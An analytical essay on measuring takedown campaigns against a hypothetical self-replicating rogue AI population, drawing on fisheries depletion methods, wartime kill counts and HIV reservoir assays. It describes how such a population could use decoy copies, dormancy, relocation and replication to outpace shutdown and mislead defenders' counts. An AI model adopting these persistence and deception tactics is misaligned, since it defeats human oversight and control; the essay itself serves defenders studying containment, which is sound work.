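|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 50% | 200 | 5% | 410 |
| 780 | 50% | 2,000 | 1% | 410 |
| 0 | – | 820 | 50% | 410 |

Defenders have destroyed half of the working copies if they face the third population, but only 1% if they face the second, which still has 1,980 running. They can't determine which population they face by collecting more weekly totals, because the numbers of decoys and working copies also change each week.

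The examples below start from the first population in the table and keep its kill rates of 50% for decoys and 5% for working copies. Both rates are invented because nobody has run such a campaign. The kill counts are averages, and actual counts would vary by chance.

### Decoys that run out

In the simplest case, the population replaces nothing it loses.

| Week | Decoys at start | Working copies at start | Kills |
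|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 410 |
| 2 | 400 | 190 | 210 |
| 3 | 200 | 181 | 109 |
| 4 | 100 | 171 | 59 |
| After week 4 | 50 | 163 | |

After four weeks, defenders have removed 79% of all instances but only 19% of the working copies. The remaining working copies now make up about three-quarters of the population. Defenders who see only the total removed and the 86% fall in weekly kills could wrongly conclude that few instances are left to find.

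Biologists have a standard way to estimate how many animals remain from a falling series of catches. Lockwood and Schneider (2000), in *Stream Fish Population Estimates by Mark-and-Recapture and Depletion Methods*, explain it for crews who catch fish in a closed stretch of stream, remove them and then fish the stretch again. If there are *N* fish and each pass catches a share *p* of those present, the first catch is *C*₁ = *pN* and the second is *C*₂ = *p*(1 − *p*)*N*. The difference between them is *p*²*N*, so

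*N* = *C*₁² / (*C*₁ − *C*₂)

In their example, a crew catches 200 fish and then 95, which implies that the stretch originally held 381.

Defenders could apply the same formula to weeks three and four, when kills averaged 109.0 and 58.6. It estimates 236 instances at the start of week three. Subtracting the 168 killed in those two weeks leaves 68, but the true number is 213, of which 163 are working copies. Lockwood and Schneider's formula for the margin of error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 133 remaining instances, so even the top of the range is far too low. The margin covers only chance variation in the kill counts, not errors in the method's assumptions.

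The method assumes that no fish enter or leave, that all are equally easy to catch, that they don't become harder to catch between passes, and that the crew's effort stays the same. The example breaks only the second assumption. Lockwood and Schneider warn that a crew can't check this assumption if it removes its catch and makes only two passes.

With three or more passes, the recommended check is to compare the catches with those a single catch rate would produce. In this example, the check wouldn't help. A single kill rate of 48% and a starting population of 850 would produce kills of 408, 212, 110 and 57, almost the same as the actual 410, 210, 109 and 59. The average kills would still pass after eight weeks, when the best-fitting single rate would imply that 7 instances were left, but 136 would remain, nearly all of them working copies. The fit depends almost entirely on the decoys because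 they make up so many of the early kills.

The same error occurs with real fish. In a study published in 1977, the biologists Bohlin and Sundström released 150 young trout into each of three closed stream sections and then removed fish up to 20 times. The first two catches were 62 and 26 in one section, 57 and 28 in another, and 66 and 25 in the third. The two-pass formula gives estimates of 107, 112 and 106 trout. Bohlin and Sundström calculated nine 95% confidence intervals from the first two, three or four catches, and eight lay entirely below 150.

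Mäntyniemi, Romakkaniemi and Arjas (2005) reanalyzed these catches in *Bayesian removal estimation of a population size under unequal catchability*. A model that assumed all trout were equally easy to catch gave estimates that were too low even with all 20 catches. A model that let the trout differ did better, but it also tended to give low estimates after four catches, because four catches contained little information about how much the trout differed. It needed about 12 catches before its estimates settled near the true number. Defenders who suspected decoys could use a model like this, but they might have to wait months for an answer, and the population would have to stay closed for that long.

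An AI population might not stay closed, since its working copies could reproduce. Suppose the decoys still run out, but the surviving working copies increase by 10% each week. Kills over the four weeks would then be 410, 210, 111 and 61. Defenders couldn't reliably distinguish this from the original series of 410, 210, 109 and 59, because chance alone would change the weekly counts by more than 2. Yet the number of working copies would have risen by 19% instead of falling by 19%.

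Waiting would eventually help in this case. By week 12 the decoys would be almost gone, and defenders would be killing about 6 copies a week if the working copies weren't reproducing and 16 if they were. But waiting works only if the population has stopped making decoys, which defenders may have no way to know.

### Decoys that the population replaces

Now suppose the population tops its decoys back up to 800 at the end of every week, while the surviving working copies again grow by 10%. Each week the working copies lose 5% and then gain 10% on what is left, a net increase of 4.5%. Over twelve weeks they grow from 200 to about 339. Weekly kills rise only from 410 to 416, because 400 of them are always decoys. By then defenders will have destroyed nearly 5,000 instances, about five times the starting population, but will face 70% more working copies than at the start.

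If the working copies weren't reproducing, their number would instead fall to 108 over the same twelve weeks, and weekly kills would drop from 410 to 406. A flat kill count can therefore occur both when a campaign is failing and when it has almost halved the number of working copies.

Weekly decoy kills level off at the same number whatever the kill rate, because the stock of decoys grows or shrinks until kills equal production. Suppose a population makes 400 decoys every week, regardless of how many are killed. If defenders kill fewer than 400 a week, decoys accumulate, and kills rise because there are more to find. If they kill more than 400, the stock shrinks and kills fall. The stock settles at 800 decoys if defenders kill 50% of them each week and at 1,600 if they kill 25%, so they kill 400 a week in either case.

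If these defenders doubled their kill rate from 25% to 50%, decoy kills would rise from 400 to 800 in the first week, then fall to 600, 500 and 450 in the following weeks and approach 400 again. The campaign would appear to work for a month and then weaken, although each decoy would still be twice as likely to be found as before. Schoener's lizards posed a similar problem, because the share with lost tails stayed the same when predators attacked twice as often.

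Suppose the population instead always topped up to 800 decoys. If defenders raised the kill rate from 50% to 75%, decoy kills would rise from 400 to 600 a week and stay there, because the population would have to make 600 decoys a week to replace its losses. Decoy kills would still equal decoy production, but the defenders' kill rate would determine both.

Replacing lost decoys also distorts the removal estimate. If the population replaces every lost decoy, the second catch is as large as the first and the formula breaks down, so defenders can at least see that something is wrong. Partial replacement is harder to notice. If the population had replaced half the decoys it lost in the first week of the original example, kills would have been 410 and then about 310, and the formula would have put the starting population at nearly 1,700 instead of the actual 1,000. Because replacement raises the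 estimate and unequal kill rates lower it, defenders who don't know the size of each effect can't tell whether their estimate is too high or too low.

A population could also make itself look more dangerous than it is by letting its decoys multiply. Suppose the stock of decoys grows by 10% a week even after losses, while the population doesn't replace any working copies. Weekly kills climb from 410 to 1,147 by week 12, while the number of working copies falls to 108. Defenders who measured the threat by kills would think it had nearly tripled. They might abandon methods that were slowly working, or turn to something as drastic as the internet shutdown that Michael Vermeer examined for RAND.

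The next table combines these assumptions. Every version begins with 410 kills in the first week.

| Decoys | Kills in week 12 if working copies fall to 108 | Kills in week 12 if working copies rise to 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Run out | 6 | 16 |
| Topped up to 800 | 406 | 416 |
| Grow by 10% a week | 1,147 | 1,157 |

The kill count changes by hundreds down a column but by only 10 across a row, even though the population at one end of the row loses nearly half its working copies and the one at the other end gains 70%. This is because, with these starting numbers, 98% of the first week's kills are decoys. If the population had only 20 decoys, or if defenders found working copies as easily as decoys, the kill count would track the number of working copies much more closely.

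### Hyperdepletion and hyperstability

Fisheries scientists can't count fish directly, so they often rely on catches. They divide the catch by the effort, such as hours of trawling, to get the catch per unit effort, or catch rate. Defenders would need to at least divide kills by effort in the same way, because a campaign that doubled its staff might double its kills with no change in the rogue population.

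Even after this correction, the catch rate depends on more than the number of fish. *Catch per unit effort modelling for stock assessment*, a review of good practice by Hoyle, Campbell and colleagues, describes it as the product of the number of fish in the area, the share of fish within reach, the share of those that the gear can catch, and how efficiently it catches them. Kills per hour of work would depend on similar factors. They would fall if defenders had destroyed most of the working copies, but also if the copies had moved to a hosting company that ignored abuse reports.

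A catch rate can fall faster than the fish population, which is called hyperdepletion and usually happens because fishers catch the easy fish first. It can also fall more slowly, which is called hyperstability, so fishing still looks good while the stock shrinks. Hicks (2013), in *The utility of catch-per-unit-effort when assessing and managing long-lived fish stocks*, uses a common formula in which the catch rate is proportional to *N*^β, where *N* is the number of fish. If β is 1, the catch rate and the population fall in proportion. If β is 2, halving the population cuts the catch rate to a quarter, which is hyperdepletion. A β below 1 means hyperstability.

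The example in which nothing is replaced shows strong hyperdepletion. Between the first and fourth weeks, kills fell to 14% of their starting level while the whole population fell to 27%, so β is about 1.5. The working copies fell only to 86%, and β would be nearly 13 if it were measured against them alone.

*Inherent bias in using aggregate CPUE to characterize abundance of fish species* (Kleiber and Maunder, 2008) proves that this bias always appears at first when a fishery adds together species that differ in how easily it catches them. The same reasoning applies to decoys and working copies. In the first week, defenders kill 410 of 1,000 instances, so the population falls by 41%, the average kill rate. Kills fall by 49% from week one to week two, because their drop equals the average kill rate weighted by each kind's share of the kills instead of its share of the population. Decoys are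 80% of the population but 98% of the kills, so this second average is closer to their 50% kill rate. Weighting by kills always gives a higher average when the kill rates differ.

The proof holds however quickly each species reproduces, but it assumes that the populations were stable before fishing began, that fishing is the main cause of the changes, and that each species stays as easy to catch as before. The bias also works in reverse, so if fishing eases off, the combined catch rate recovers faster than the number of fish.

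Using a standard model of population growth, Kleiber and Maunder found that a mixture of two species is hyperstable in the long run only if the species that is easier to catch also reproduces faster, and by a larger factor. If it is twice as easy to catch, for example, it must reproduce more than twice as fast. They considered this unlikely for fish, because fishers often prefer large species, which tend to reproduce slowly. A decoy population could easily meet the condition, because its owner would want decoys that are easy to find and quick to replace. Topping them up every week is an extreme case. A population should therefore typically show hyperdepletion when its decoys are running out and hyperstability when it keeps replacing them.

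Hyperstability is common in fisheries. *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?* (Harley, Myers and Dunn, 2001) compared 297 series of catch rates with independent estimates from research trawls. It found that catch rates most likely stayed high as numbers fell for cod, flatfish and the wider group of cod-like fish, with an average β between 0.64 and 0.75. At a β of 0.7, losing 90% of the fish would lower the catch rate by only 80%, so the remaining population would look twice as large as it was. The paper's simulations suggested that the method overstated β by about 10%, so the true effect may be somewhat stronger.

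These fisheries had no decoys, so their hyperstability has other causes. Hicks explains that many species gather in a smaller area as their numbers fall, and that catches stay high because fishing boats go where the remaining fish are instead of searching at random. If defenders kept returning to the hosting companies where they had found copies before, their kill count could similarly stay high for a while even as copies became scarce everywhere else.

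Hyperdepletion also occurs. Hicks analyzed four stocks of orange roughy, a long-lived deep-sea fish, and estimated an 83% probability that another stock of the species would show it. The experiment in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of vulnerability to hook‐and‐line fishing* shows how it can arise within a single species. Anglers fished for 94 carp in three ponds and caught 38 in the first 84 hours, but only 11 more in the next 156. The catch rate fell by about 84%, although nearly half the carp remained uncaught. The carp they caught had been bolder, on average, than the rest. Working copies could differ in the same way, so even without decoys, the kill count could fall faster than the population.

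The catch rate can even fall when the number of fish doesn't. In *Linking angling catch rates and fish learning under catch-and-release regulations*, Askey and colleagues (2006) describe fishing five small Canadian lakes for rainbow trout and releasing every fish they caught. Catch rates still dropped sharply within 7–10 days. The model that best explained the results combined learning by the trout with initial differences in how easy individual fish were to catch. AI copies might also learn from takedowns, and unlike trout they could warn one another. Kills would then fall because the survivors had become more careful.

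*Modeling Exploitation in Recreational Fisheries and Implications for Effort Management* (Cox and Walters, 2002) describes a model in which fish move between a state where anglers can catch them and one where they can't. The harder anglers fish, the fewer catchable fish are left, so each hour of fishing yields less. If AI instances were detectable only while copying themselves or communicating, a large campaign against them might soon exhaust the detectable ones. Kills per hour would then drop even though many dormant instances remained.

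Fisheries managers usually fear hyperstability more, because it encourages them to allow too much fishing. Hyperdepletion makes them too cautious, which reduces the catch somewhat but protects the fish. Defenders want to eliminate a population, so hyperdepletion would be the more dangerous error for them if it led them to stop early. Hyperstability might lead them to give up on a campaign that was working. A steady kill count would also hide any growth in the number of working copies.

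### When spawning outpaces takedown

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a condition for when takedowns would fail to end a population. They define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and spending its own resources, with no need for continuing human involvement. At one stage of their roadmap, such an agent can set up new copies of itself on rented machines and treat any one machine as disposable. What persists is then the lineage, meaning the whole line of copies, and it survives when

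λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which the lineage brings new viable instances online, and λ_takedown is the effective rate at which others remove them.

The condition is valid if every instance is a working copy. If some are decoys, both rates must be calculated from working copies alone, because including decoys can make the condition seem met when it isn't, or the reverse. The table shows the results with and without decoys for the first week of two earlier examples.

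| | Decoys run out, working copies reproduce | Decoys multiply, working copies don't |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of any kind | 19 | 480 |
| Kills of any kind | 410 | 410 |
| New working copies | 19 | 0 |
| Working copies killed | 10 | 10 |
| What the totals suggest | Dying out | Growing |
| What happens to the working copies | They increase | They decrease |

Qu and colleagues specify that new instances must be viable, which might exclude stripped-down decoys from the spawning rate. But they don't discuss decoys, and defenders would probably use their whole kill count as the takedown rate. Leaving decoys out of the spawning rate but not the kill count would make the comparison worse than including them in both. In the topped-up example, defenders who correctly estimated 19 new working copies a week and compared that with 410 kills would expect a quick victory, even though the population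 was growing.

The number of working copies in that example stops growing if defenders raise the kill rate for them from 5% to about 9%, which in the first week means killing 18 instead of 10. If defenders did this by shifting effort away from decoys and killed 100 fewer of them, their total kill count would drop from 410 to 318 in the week when they began to contain the population. A manager who judged the campaign by total kills would probably object to the change.

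Killing decoys can still hurt the population. A population that pays its own way must cover its costs, which Qu and colleagues treat as a separate condition for survival. Decoys add to those costs and bring in nothing unless they also do paid work. If each decoy needed a twentieth of a working copy's resources, as in the earlier saturation example, 400 replacements a week would use about as much as 20 working copies. The population adds roughly that many working copies each week, so replacing decoys could halve its potential growth. Defenders who made decoys more expensive to replace could lower the spawning rate of working copies without finding any of them.

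Complete decoys can also take over from working copies. If the population promoted 15 decoys a week to useful work, those 15 would count toward the spawning rate of working copies. Defenders who destroyed every working copy but left such decoys running would not have ended the lineage. Killing complete decoys therefore reduces the population's reserve, even when it doesn't immediately change the number of working copies.

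The condition also concerns averages, and a small lineage can die out by chance. In a standard model in which each copy spawns and dies independently, a lineage that spawns twice as fast as defenders remove it still has a 50% chance of dying out if it starts from one working copy. If it starts from ten, the chance is about one in a thousand. A campaign that reduced a population to its last few working copies could therefore succeed without meeting the condition, but with 400 decoy kills a week, defenders would find it hard to tell how few working copies were left.

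## Campaigns in which counted kills overstated progress

Armies, air forces and police have often measured their progress by what they destroyed. Their counts were too high partly because they included decoys, but also because people counted the same kill twice or, to please their superiors, reported successes they couldn't prove. Even an exact count is misleading if the enemy has already replaced what it lost.

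### Tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to stop its attacks on Kosovo's Albanian population. Pilots generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid air defenses, and clouds often hid the ground. Three very different sets of figures later appeared for the Yugoslav army equipment the pilots had hit.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
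|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 (tanks only) | 18 | 20 |

*Disjointed War*, RAND's 2002 study of the campaign, notes that the Pentagon's briefing didn't specify whether NATO had destroyed, damaged or merely attacked this equipment. Defense Secretary William Cohen nevertheless told reporters that NATO had destroyed more than half of the artillery in Kosovo and more than a third of the armored vehicles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* calls the numbers a tentative estimate that the Pentagon gave because the media demanded one.

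For the September figures, a team under Brigadier General John Corley checked almost 2,000 pilot reports and visited 429 sites. It accepted a strike if at least two sources confirmed that an aircraft had dropped a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target. Those sources could be the pilot's mission report and the cockpit video, and a good decoy might fool both.

Newsweek took its figures from a separate NATO team of 30 specialists who searched for wrecks. The team could verify only 58 of 744 strikes that NATO had called confirmed, according to The Independent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) objects that Newsweek had only a working draft of one part of the team's findings.

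A British minister's answer in Hansard (2000) explains much of the gap between 93 and 14. The 93 were tanks and self-propelled guns that NATO believed it had destroyed or damaged. NATO had physical evidence that 26 of them were destroyed, including 14 tanks, so Newsweek's figure matched NATO's own count of destroyed tanks. Barry, one of the Newsweek reporters, and Aubin, his main critic, kept arguing in print about which number was right, although the two numbers measured different things.

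The disagreement is about the other 67, which NATO counted as hits without finding a wreck. Corley said the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged equipment, and aircrews reported that vehicles they struck one day were gone the next. *Disjointed War* doubts that this happened often, because the specialists found no drag marks and the Yugoslav army had few vehicles that could move a disabled tank and would have had to use them under air attack. The RAND study considers it more likely that some weapons missed and others did damage that crews could repair on the spot.

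Yugoslavia's yearly arms control declarations also suggest that its losses were small. Between 1999 and 2000, its stock of main battle tanks fell by nine, from 1,025 to 1,016, and its stock of artillery and mortars fell by 15, from 3,413 to 3,398. NATO found 14 wrecked tanks, so the declarations can't be an exact record of combat losses. Yugoslavia may have misreported its stocks or replaced some of what it lost.

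The Independent also reported how NATO classified 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. That classification is the best available evidence of how much decoys contributed to the overcount.

| What NATO concluded | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed, wreck found | 26 | 14% |
| Hit, according to several sources | 67 | 37% |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 | 33% |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 | 10% |
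| Decoy | 9 | 5% |

NATO rejected 88 of the 181 claims. Decoys accounted for 10% of the rejected claims and duplicates for 22%, while the other 60 claims lacked evidence. The true share of decoys was probably higher, because some of those 60 strikes could have hit unidentified decoys. If all of them had, decoys would make up 78% of the rejected claims. Some of the 67 accepted hits may also have been on decoys.

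Decoys and double counting can also overlap. The Serbs protected one bridge by building a fake out of polyethylene sheeting 300 meters away, which NATO "destroyed" many times. They made fake tanks out of black logs and old truck wheels, and these took many more hits than the real tanks. An analyst who found five reports of strikes on one log tank might record four duplicates and one decoy, although the decoy had caused all five reports. A pilot who flew in the campaign recalls in NDU Press (2019) that decoys became more common as the war went on.

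Reinforcement also made the kill count less meaningful. Yugoslav losses on the Pentagon's chart rose fastest after May 29, but the number of Yugoslav ground forces in Kosovo more than tripled during the fighting. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, argued that the bombing had kept heavy equipment hidden and ineffective. That can be an achievement even if few tanks are destroyed, and a takedown campaign might similarly force AI copies to stay dormant. But Yugoslav forces continued to attack civilians in Kosovo throughout the bombing.

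### The last British fighters

In the summer of 1940, the German air force tried to destroy Britain's fighter force so that an invasion could follow. The historian Horst Boog explains in the RAF Museum's *The Battle Re-Thought* how the German air force's intelligence chief, Colonel Schmid, estimated the number of British fighters left. Schmid subtracted the kills that German pilots claimed from the strength he thought Britain had started with. The claims were too high, and he also believed that Britain could build only 200 fighters a month, less than half the true number.

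At the beginning of August, Fighter Command had 558 Spitfires and Hurricanes ready for combat, according to *Backs to the Wall*. German estimates at about that time ranged from 400 to 675 fighters. *The Rise and Fall of the German Air Force* (March, Lee and Barraclough, 1948) reports that German intelligence thought the number had dropped to about 100 by late August and then recovered to about 350. According to Boog, German intelligence put it at 150–300 in early September. On September 1, Fighter Command still had 558 ready for combat, because new and repaired aircraft had made up for its losses.

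Fighter Command lost 290 aircraft between August 19 and September 6. Subtracting those from the starting figure of 558 and adding 19 days of production at Schmid's estimated rate leaves roughly 390. Even an analyst who counted British losses perfectly would have missed about 165 fighters by underestimating production. Exaggerated claims and any mistake in the starting figure would have to account for the rest of the error.

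Both sides in the Battle of Britain exaggerated the number of aircraft they shot down. RAF Museum's *Citizen Airman 2* reports that the British claimed to have destroyed 2,692 German aircraft between July 10 and October 31, 1940, but German records listed 1,733 lost and another 643 damaged. The British claims exceeded the recorded losses by 55%, even though many of the aircraft fell on British soil. A government minister later insisted that pilots had made the claims in good faith, which is plausible, since two pilots who fire at the same aircraft can each honestly believe they shot it down.

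On September 7, the Luftwaffe moved its main attack from British airfields to London, partly because the German estimates had led it to believe that Fighter Command was nearly finished and would use up its last aircraft defending the capital. Hitler's anger over British raids on Berlin also contributed, and few documents survive to show how much each reason mattered. Historians disagree about how close the attacks on the airfields had come to success. *Backs to the Wall* describes the fighter group in southeast England as dangerously close to being overwhelmed, while Boog thinks it could have withdrawn beyond the range of German fighters or brought in reinforcements.

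Some German commanders doubted the estimates. At a conference in early September, Field Marshal Kesselring thought that the RAF was finished, while Field Marshal Sperrle thought it had 1,000 aircraft left. The Luftwaffe's signals intelligence service had better figures than Schmid's, but March and colleagues write that officers who praised British fighters risked serious disapproval. Crews of the twin-engine Messerschmitt 110 made what March and colleagues call "fantastic claims of victories", and because commanders believed them, they kept the aircraft in service after it had failed as an escort.

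Fighter Command did have serious problems, but German intelligence missed them. The reserve of Spitfires and Hurricanes ready to issue fell from 292 on August 10 to 127 on September 7. Squadrons averaged only 17 or 18 pilots instead of 26, a shortage that German intelligence didn't consider at all. An AI population could similarly keep a constant number of copies running while it used up its money or stolen accounts, and defenders who watched only the count would miss this.

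Decoys had no obvious part in German pilots' air combat claims, but the British did use deception at their radar stations. After German bombers hit a station, the British often sent out a false signal to make it seem to be working. The Luftwaffe underestimated the damage it had done, concluded that attacking the stations was futile, and soon stopped.

### The body count in Vietnam

The US Army in Vietnam had no advancing front line to measure progress by, so it relied heavily on the body count, the number of enemy dead. General William Westmoreland's strategy aimed for a "crossover point", at which American forces would remove enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them.

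War on the Rocks argues that the Vietnam War body count, which critics have often treated as worthless, was probably off by no more than 15–20%, judging by what is now known about North Vietnamese casualties. Small infantry patrols had the most opportunity to inflate their reports, but the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, whose kills were estimated more conservatively.

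War Room (2026) describes a 60-item survey that Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, sent to 173 Army generals who had held command in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Most of those who answered thought that units had often inflated the body count. Officers whose superiors judged them by the body count had a reason to inflate it, and soldiers sometimes counted dead civilians as enemy fighters.

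These accounts are compatible if the errors offset one another. Many communist soldiers died where neither American nor South Vietnamese troops could count them, so inflated reports may have made up for unreported deaths. The total could then be roughly right even though many individual reports were false. A roughly correct total would do little to help a commander who used the reports to decide which units or methods were working.

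An accurate count wouldn't have made the strategy work either, because North Vietnam could replace its losses. Suppose American forces killed 5,000 soldiers in a month and reported 6,000. If North Vietnam added 7,000 that month, the enemy force would have grown even if the reported figure had been correct. The exaggerated reports caused a scandal, but replacement did more to make the count misleading. American estimates of communist strength were also usually much too low, which made the deaths look like a larger share of the enemy force than they were.

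### Botnets that came back

When police and companies break up a criminal botnet, they usually announce how many servers or domain names they seized. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware to the computers it infected. They later used those servers to remove Emotet from infected machines. By November, computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing a new version of Emotet.

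Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data, recovered faster. In May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies announced that they had taken down or blocked 2,300 of its domains, and the authorities also took over its operators' control panel, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*. Among customers of the security company Trend Micro, the number of accounts that Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May, then returned to its usual level during June and July. These customers may not be typical of all victims, but the recovery makes a lasting loss of capacity unlikely.

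Later in 2025, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro recorded a marked decline in Lumma's activity but soon observed new behavior that helped the malware keep operating. Meanwhile, many of Lumma's customers had moved to two rival programs, Vidar and StealC. Anyone tracking only Lumma would have recorded a success, even though at least some of the same criminals were presumably stealing data with other tools.

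An international police operation dismantled DanaBot in May 2025, but researchers detected a new version that November. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) reports that the malware's operators had rebuilt their control servers on Tor, a network that hides a server's location.

Nothing in these cases suggests that the announced figures were false or included decoys. The 2,300 domains were real, but the operators could replace them at little cost, and they still had their software, their customers and the skill to set up more servers. A count of closed accounts would similarly overstate progress against an AI population that could open new ones, even if every closed account had been running a working copy.

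### How the Allies graded U-boat sinkings

The Allied navies in the Second World War kept a much more reliable count, although their targets were underwater and often sank without leaving a trace. A British Admiralty committee graded each reported attack on a submarine. *The Archaeology of Second World War U-boat Losses in the English Channel* (McCartney, 2020) lists the grades.

| Grade | Meaning |
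|---|---|
| A | Known sunk, with conclusive evidence |
| B | Probably sunk, but without enough evidence for an A |
| C | Probably damaged, and possibly sunk |
| D | Probably damaged enough to return to base |
| E | Probably slightly damaged |
| F | Insufficient evidence of damage |
| G | U-boat present but undamaged |
| H | Insufficient evidence that a U-boat was present |
| I | Target was not a submarine |

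Survivors or identifiable material from the submarine could justify a grade of A. The committee's members were trained staff officers who followed written guidelines, and one of them could see secret intelligence on U-boat movements. Unlike most kill counts, their scale also had grades for attacks on the wrong target. After the war, American reviewers recommended lowering an attack off Florida from B to I because German records placed no U-boat in the area.

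Of 276 attacks on U-boats in the first three months of 1943, the Allies classed 27 as sinkings or probable sinkings and judged that the U-boat had escaped undamaged in 200, according to Royal Australian Navy figures (1944). NATO, by contrast, accepted more than half of its pilots' claims in Kosovo.

After the war, the US Navy compared the A and B grades with the enemy's own lists of losses. ibiblio's *Agreement Between Allied Assessments of Attacks on U-boats and the Results Revealed* gives the results.

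| Submarines | Known sunk (A) | Probably sunk (B) | A and B together | Enemy's list of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 72 | 7 | 79 | 80 |
| German | 391 | 213 | 604 | 643 |
| Japanese | 38 | 62 | 100 | 123 |
| All | 501 | 283 | 783 | 846 |

The combined figure was about 7% too low, whereas the other campaigns' counts were generally too high. (The printed totals are off by one, since 501 and 283 add to 784.) If the Allies had counted only the A grades, they would have missed about 41% of the losses. Part of the shortfall came from submarines lost unseen to mines or accidents. The evidence was weakest in the campaign against Japan, partly because damaged Japanese submarines seldom surfaced and because Allied ships in the Pacific often had other duties and couldn't stay to search for debris.

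The Allies' total count of sunk submarines was more accurate than their individual B ("probably sunk") grades. Some submarines graded B had survived, while others sank after attacks that received lower grades, and the two errors roughly canceled out in the total. They didn't cancel out between July 1940 and March 1941, when the Allies counted 20 German submarines as sunk or probably sunk but Germany had lost only 13.

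McCartney tested individual assessments by diving on English Channel wrecks from the last year of the war. No submarine graded A has turned out to have survived. Of the 28 sinkings that the Admiralty's 1946 list placed in the Channel, 20 matched what he found or had strong evidence from survivors. In three other cases there was a wreck, but apparently of a different U-boat. Divers have also found ten wrecks that the list didn't place there. Taking both kinds of error into account, he puts the list's accuracy at 57%.

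The committee's accuracy depended heavily on intelligence from outside the battle. It was 81% in the summer of 1944, when British codebreakers were reading many U-boat messages. It fell to 36% after U-boats mostly stopped using their radios, even though the committee's standards hadn't changed. A takedown campaign might lose accuracy in the same way if AI copies stopped sending messages that defenders could intercept.

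Strict grading probably reduced wishful thinking. In the First World War, Britain paid prize money for destroyed U-boats, which gave crews a reason to claim them. McCartney (2019), in *The Archaeology of First World War U-boat Losses in the English Channel*, found that only 48% of the 37 assessments in the Admiralty's 1919 list were correct, and in a later study he attributed some of the errors to wishful thinking. The Allies demanded better evidence in the Second World War partly because they had overestimated sinkings in the First.

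### How much of the error came from decoys

Kosovo is the only one of these campaigns with a published figure for decoys. Decoys account for at least 10% of the tank claims that NATO rejected, and possibly much more, but duplicate claims account for about twice as many of the identified errors. The Germans in 1940, the Americans in Vietnam and the police who seized Lumma's domains would have had nearly the same problems without decoys. Their most serious mistake, or the one their figures made easy to make, was to treat their opponents' losses as permanent.

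Decoys can matter far more when they are plentiful, as in Ukraine, where they made up nearly half of the drones intercepted in December 2025. An AI population that could easily make many decoys might be closer to that case than to Kosovo. Its decoys could also be harder to identify afterwards. NATO's inspectors could tell a pile of logs from a tank once they reached it, but a complete decoy copy is a real copy of the AI.

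## Telling working copies from decoys

Any decoy that takes fewer resources to make than the real thing must leave something out, as a fake tank made of logs leaves out the engine, so defenders can test for what is missing. These tests work best when the missing part is something a working copy needs. Some antibodies ignore hepatitis B's empty particles because the particles lack a part that the working virus needs. Testing would help defenders choose their targets before a takedown and work out afterwards how many of the copies they destroyed were working ones.

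### Counting complete HIV genomes

HIV researchers have spent years on a similar counting problem. The virus inserts a copy of its genetic code, called a provirus, into the DNA of the immune cells it infects. Drugs can stop HIV from spreading but leave proviruses behind in long-lived cells. Some of these proviruses are defective, and only the intact ones can restart the infection if a patient stops taking the drugs.

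Most latent HIV-1 proviruses are defective. In *A novel quantitative approach for measuring the reservoir of latent HIV-1 proviruses*, Bruner, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined 431 nearly complete sequences from 28 adults and found that only 2.4% were intact. The others had deletions, which removed about half the genome on average, mutations that disabled most of the virus's genes, or both.

Older tests detected one short stretch of viral DNA, which a provirus can still contain after losing half its genome. In most of these tests, fewer than 10% of the proviruses found were intact. *Sequence Evaluation and Comparative Analysis of Novel Assays* describes a more than 100-fold gap between counts from DNA tests and counts of virus that can replicate. Defective proviruses explain much of the gap, but the replication tests also miss some intact proviruses.

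An overcount this large can hide a successful treatment. Suppose a test detects 1,000 proviruses, of which 100 are intact. A drug that destroyed 90 of the intact ones would lower the count only to 910, a 9% drop that researchers might dismiss as measurement error.

The intact proviral DNA assay, developed by Bruner and colleagues, looks for two stretches of the genome at once. They chose the stretches so that more than 90% of proviruses with deletions would lack at least one, and added a probe to exclude proviruses with the most common harmful mutations. The assay divides a sample into droplets so small that few contain more than one provirus. A droplet with both stretches counts as an intact provirus, and a droplet with only one counts as defective. Preparing the sample breaks some of the DNA, which can make an intact provirus look like two defective ones. The researchers correct for this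 by measuring how often a human gene in the same sample breaks over the same distance.

The assay excludes 97% of defective proviruses, compared with 30% for a widely used older test. Yet only about 70% of the proviruses it classifies as intact are intact, because defective proviruses are so common that the few percent it misses make up much of that group. *Q4ddPCR* (Scheck, Melzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 51–70%.

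This error grows as treatment succeeds. In *Impact of misclassified defective proviruses on HIV reservoir measurements*, Reeves, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to patient data and estimated that the assay misclassifies about 5% of defective proviruses as intact. At first, these made up 27% of its intact count. In the model, the number of intact proviruses halves every 46 months, and the number of defective ones halves every 320 months. At those rates, the true number of intact proviruses would fall by 84% in ten years, but the assay's count would fall by only 67%, and nearly two-thirds of that count would be defective. A campaign that removed working copies while the population kept replacing its decoys would make the defenders' test less reliable in the same way.

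Reeves and colleagues could also match the data by assuming that a third of the intact proviruses last much longer than the rest and that only 1% of defective ones pass as intact. The counts alone therefore couldn't show whether the decline had slowed because the remaining intact proviruses were hardier or because more of those counted as intact were defective.

The assay can also miss intact proviruses altogether. *HIV-1 diversity considerations in the application of the Intact Proviral DNA Assay* reports that the assay failed in 13 of 46 people, apparently because their virus differed from the usual sequence where the probes attach. The researchers had enough material to look for live virus in 11 of the 13, and found it in all 11. A working copy that ran unusual software might similarly escape a test built around typical copies.

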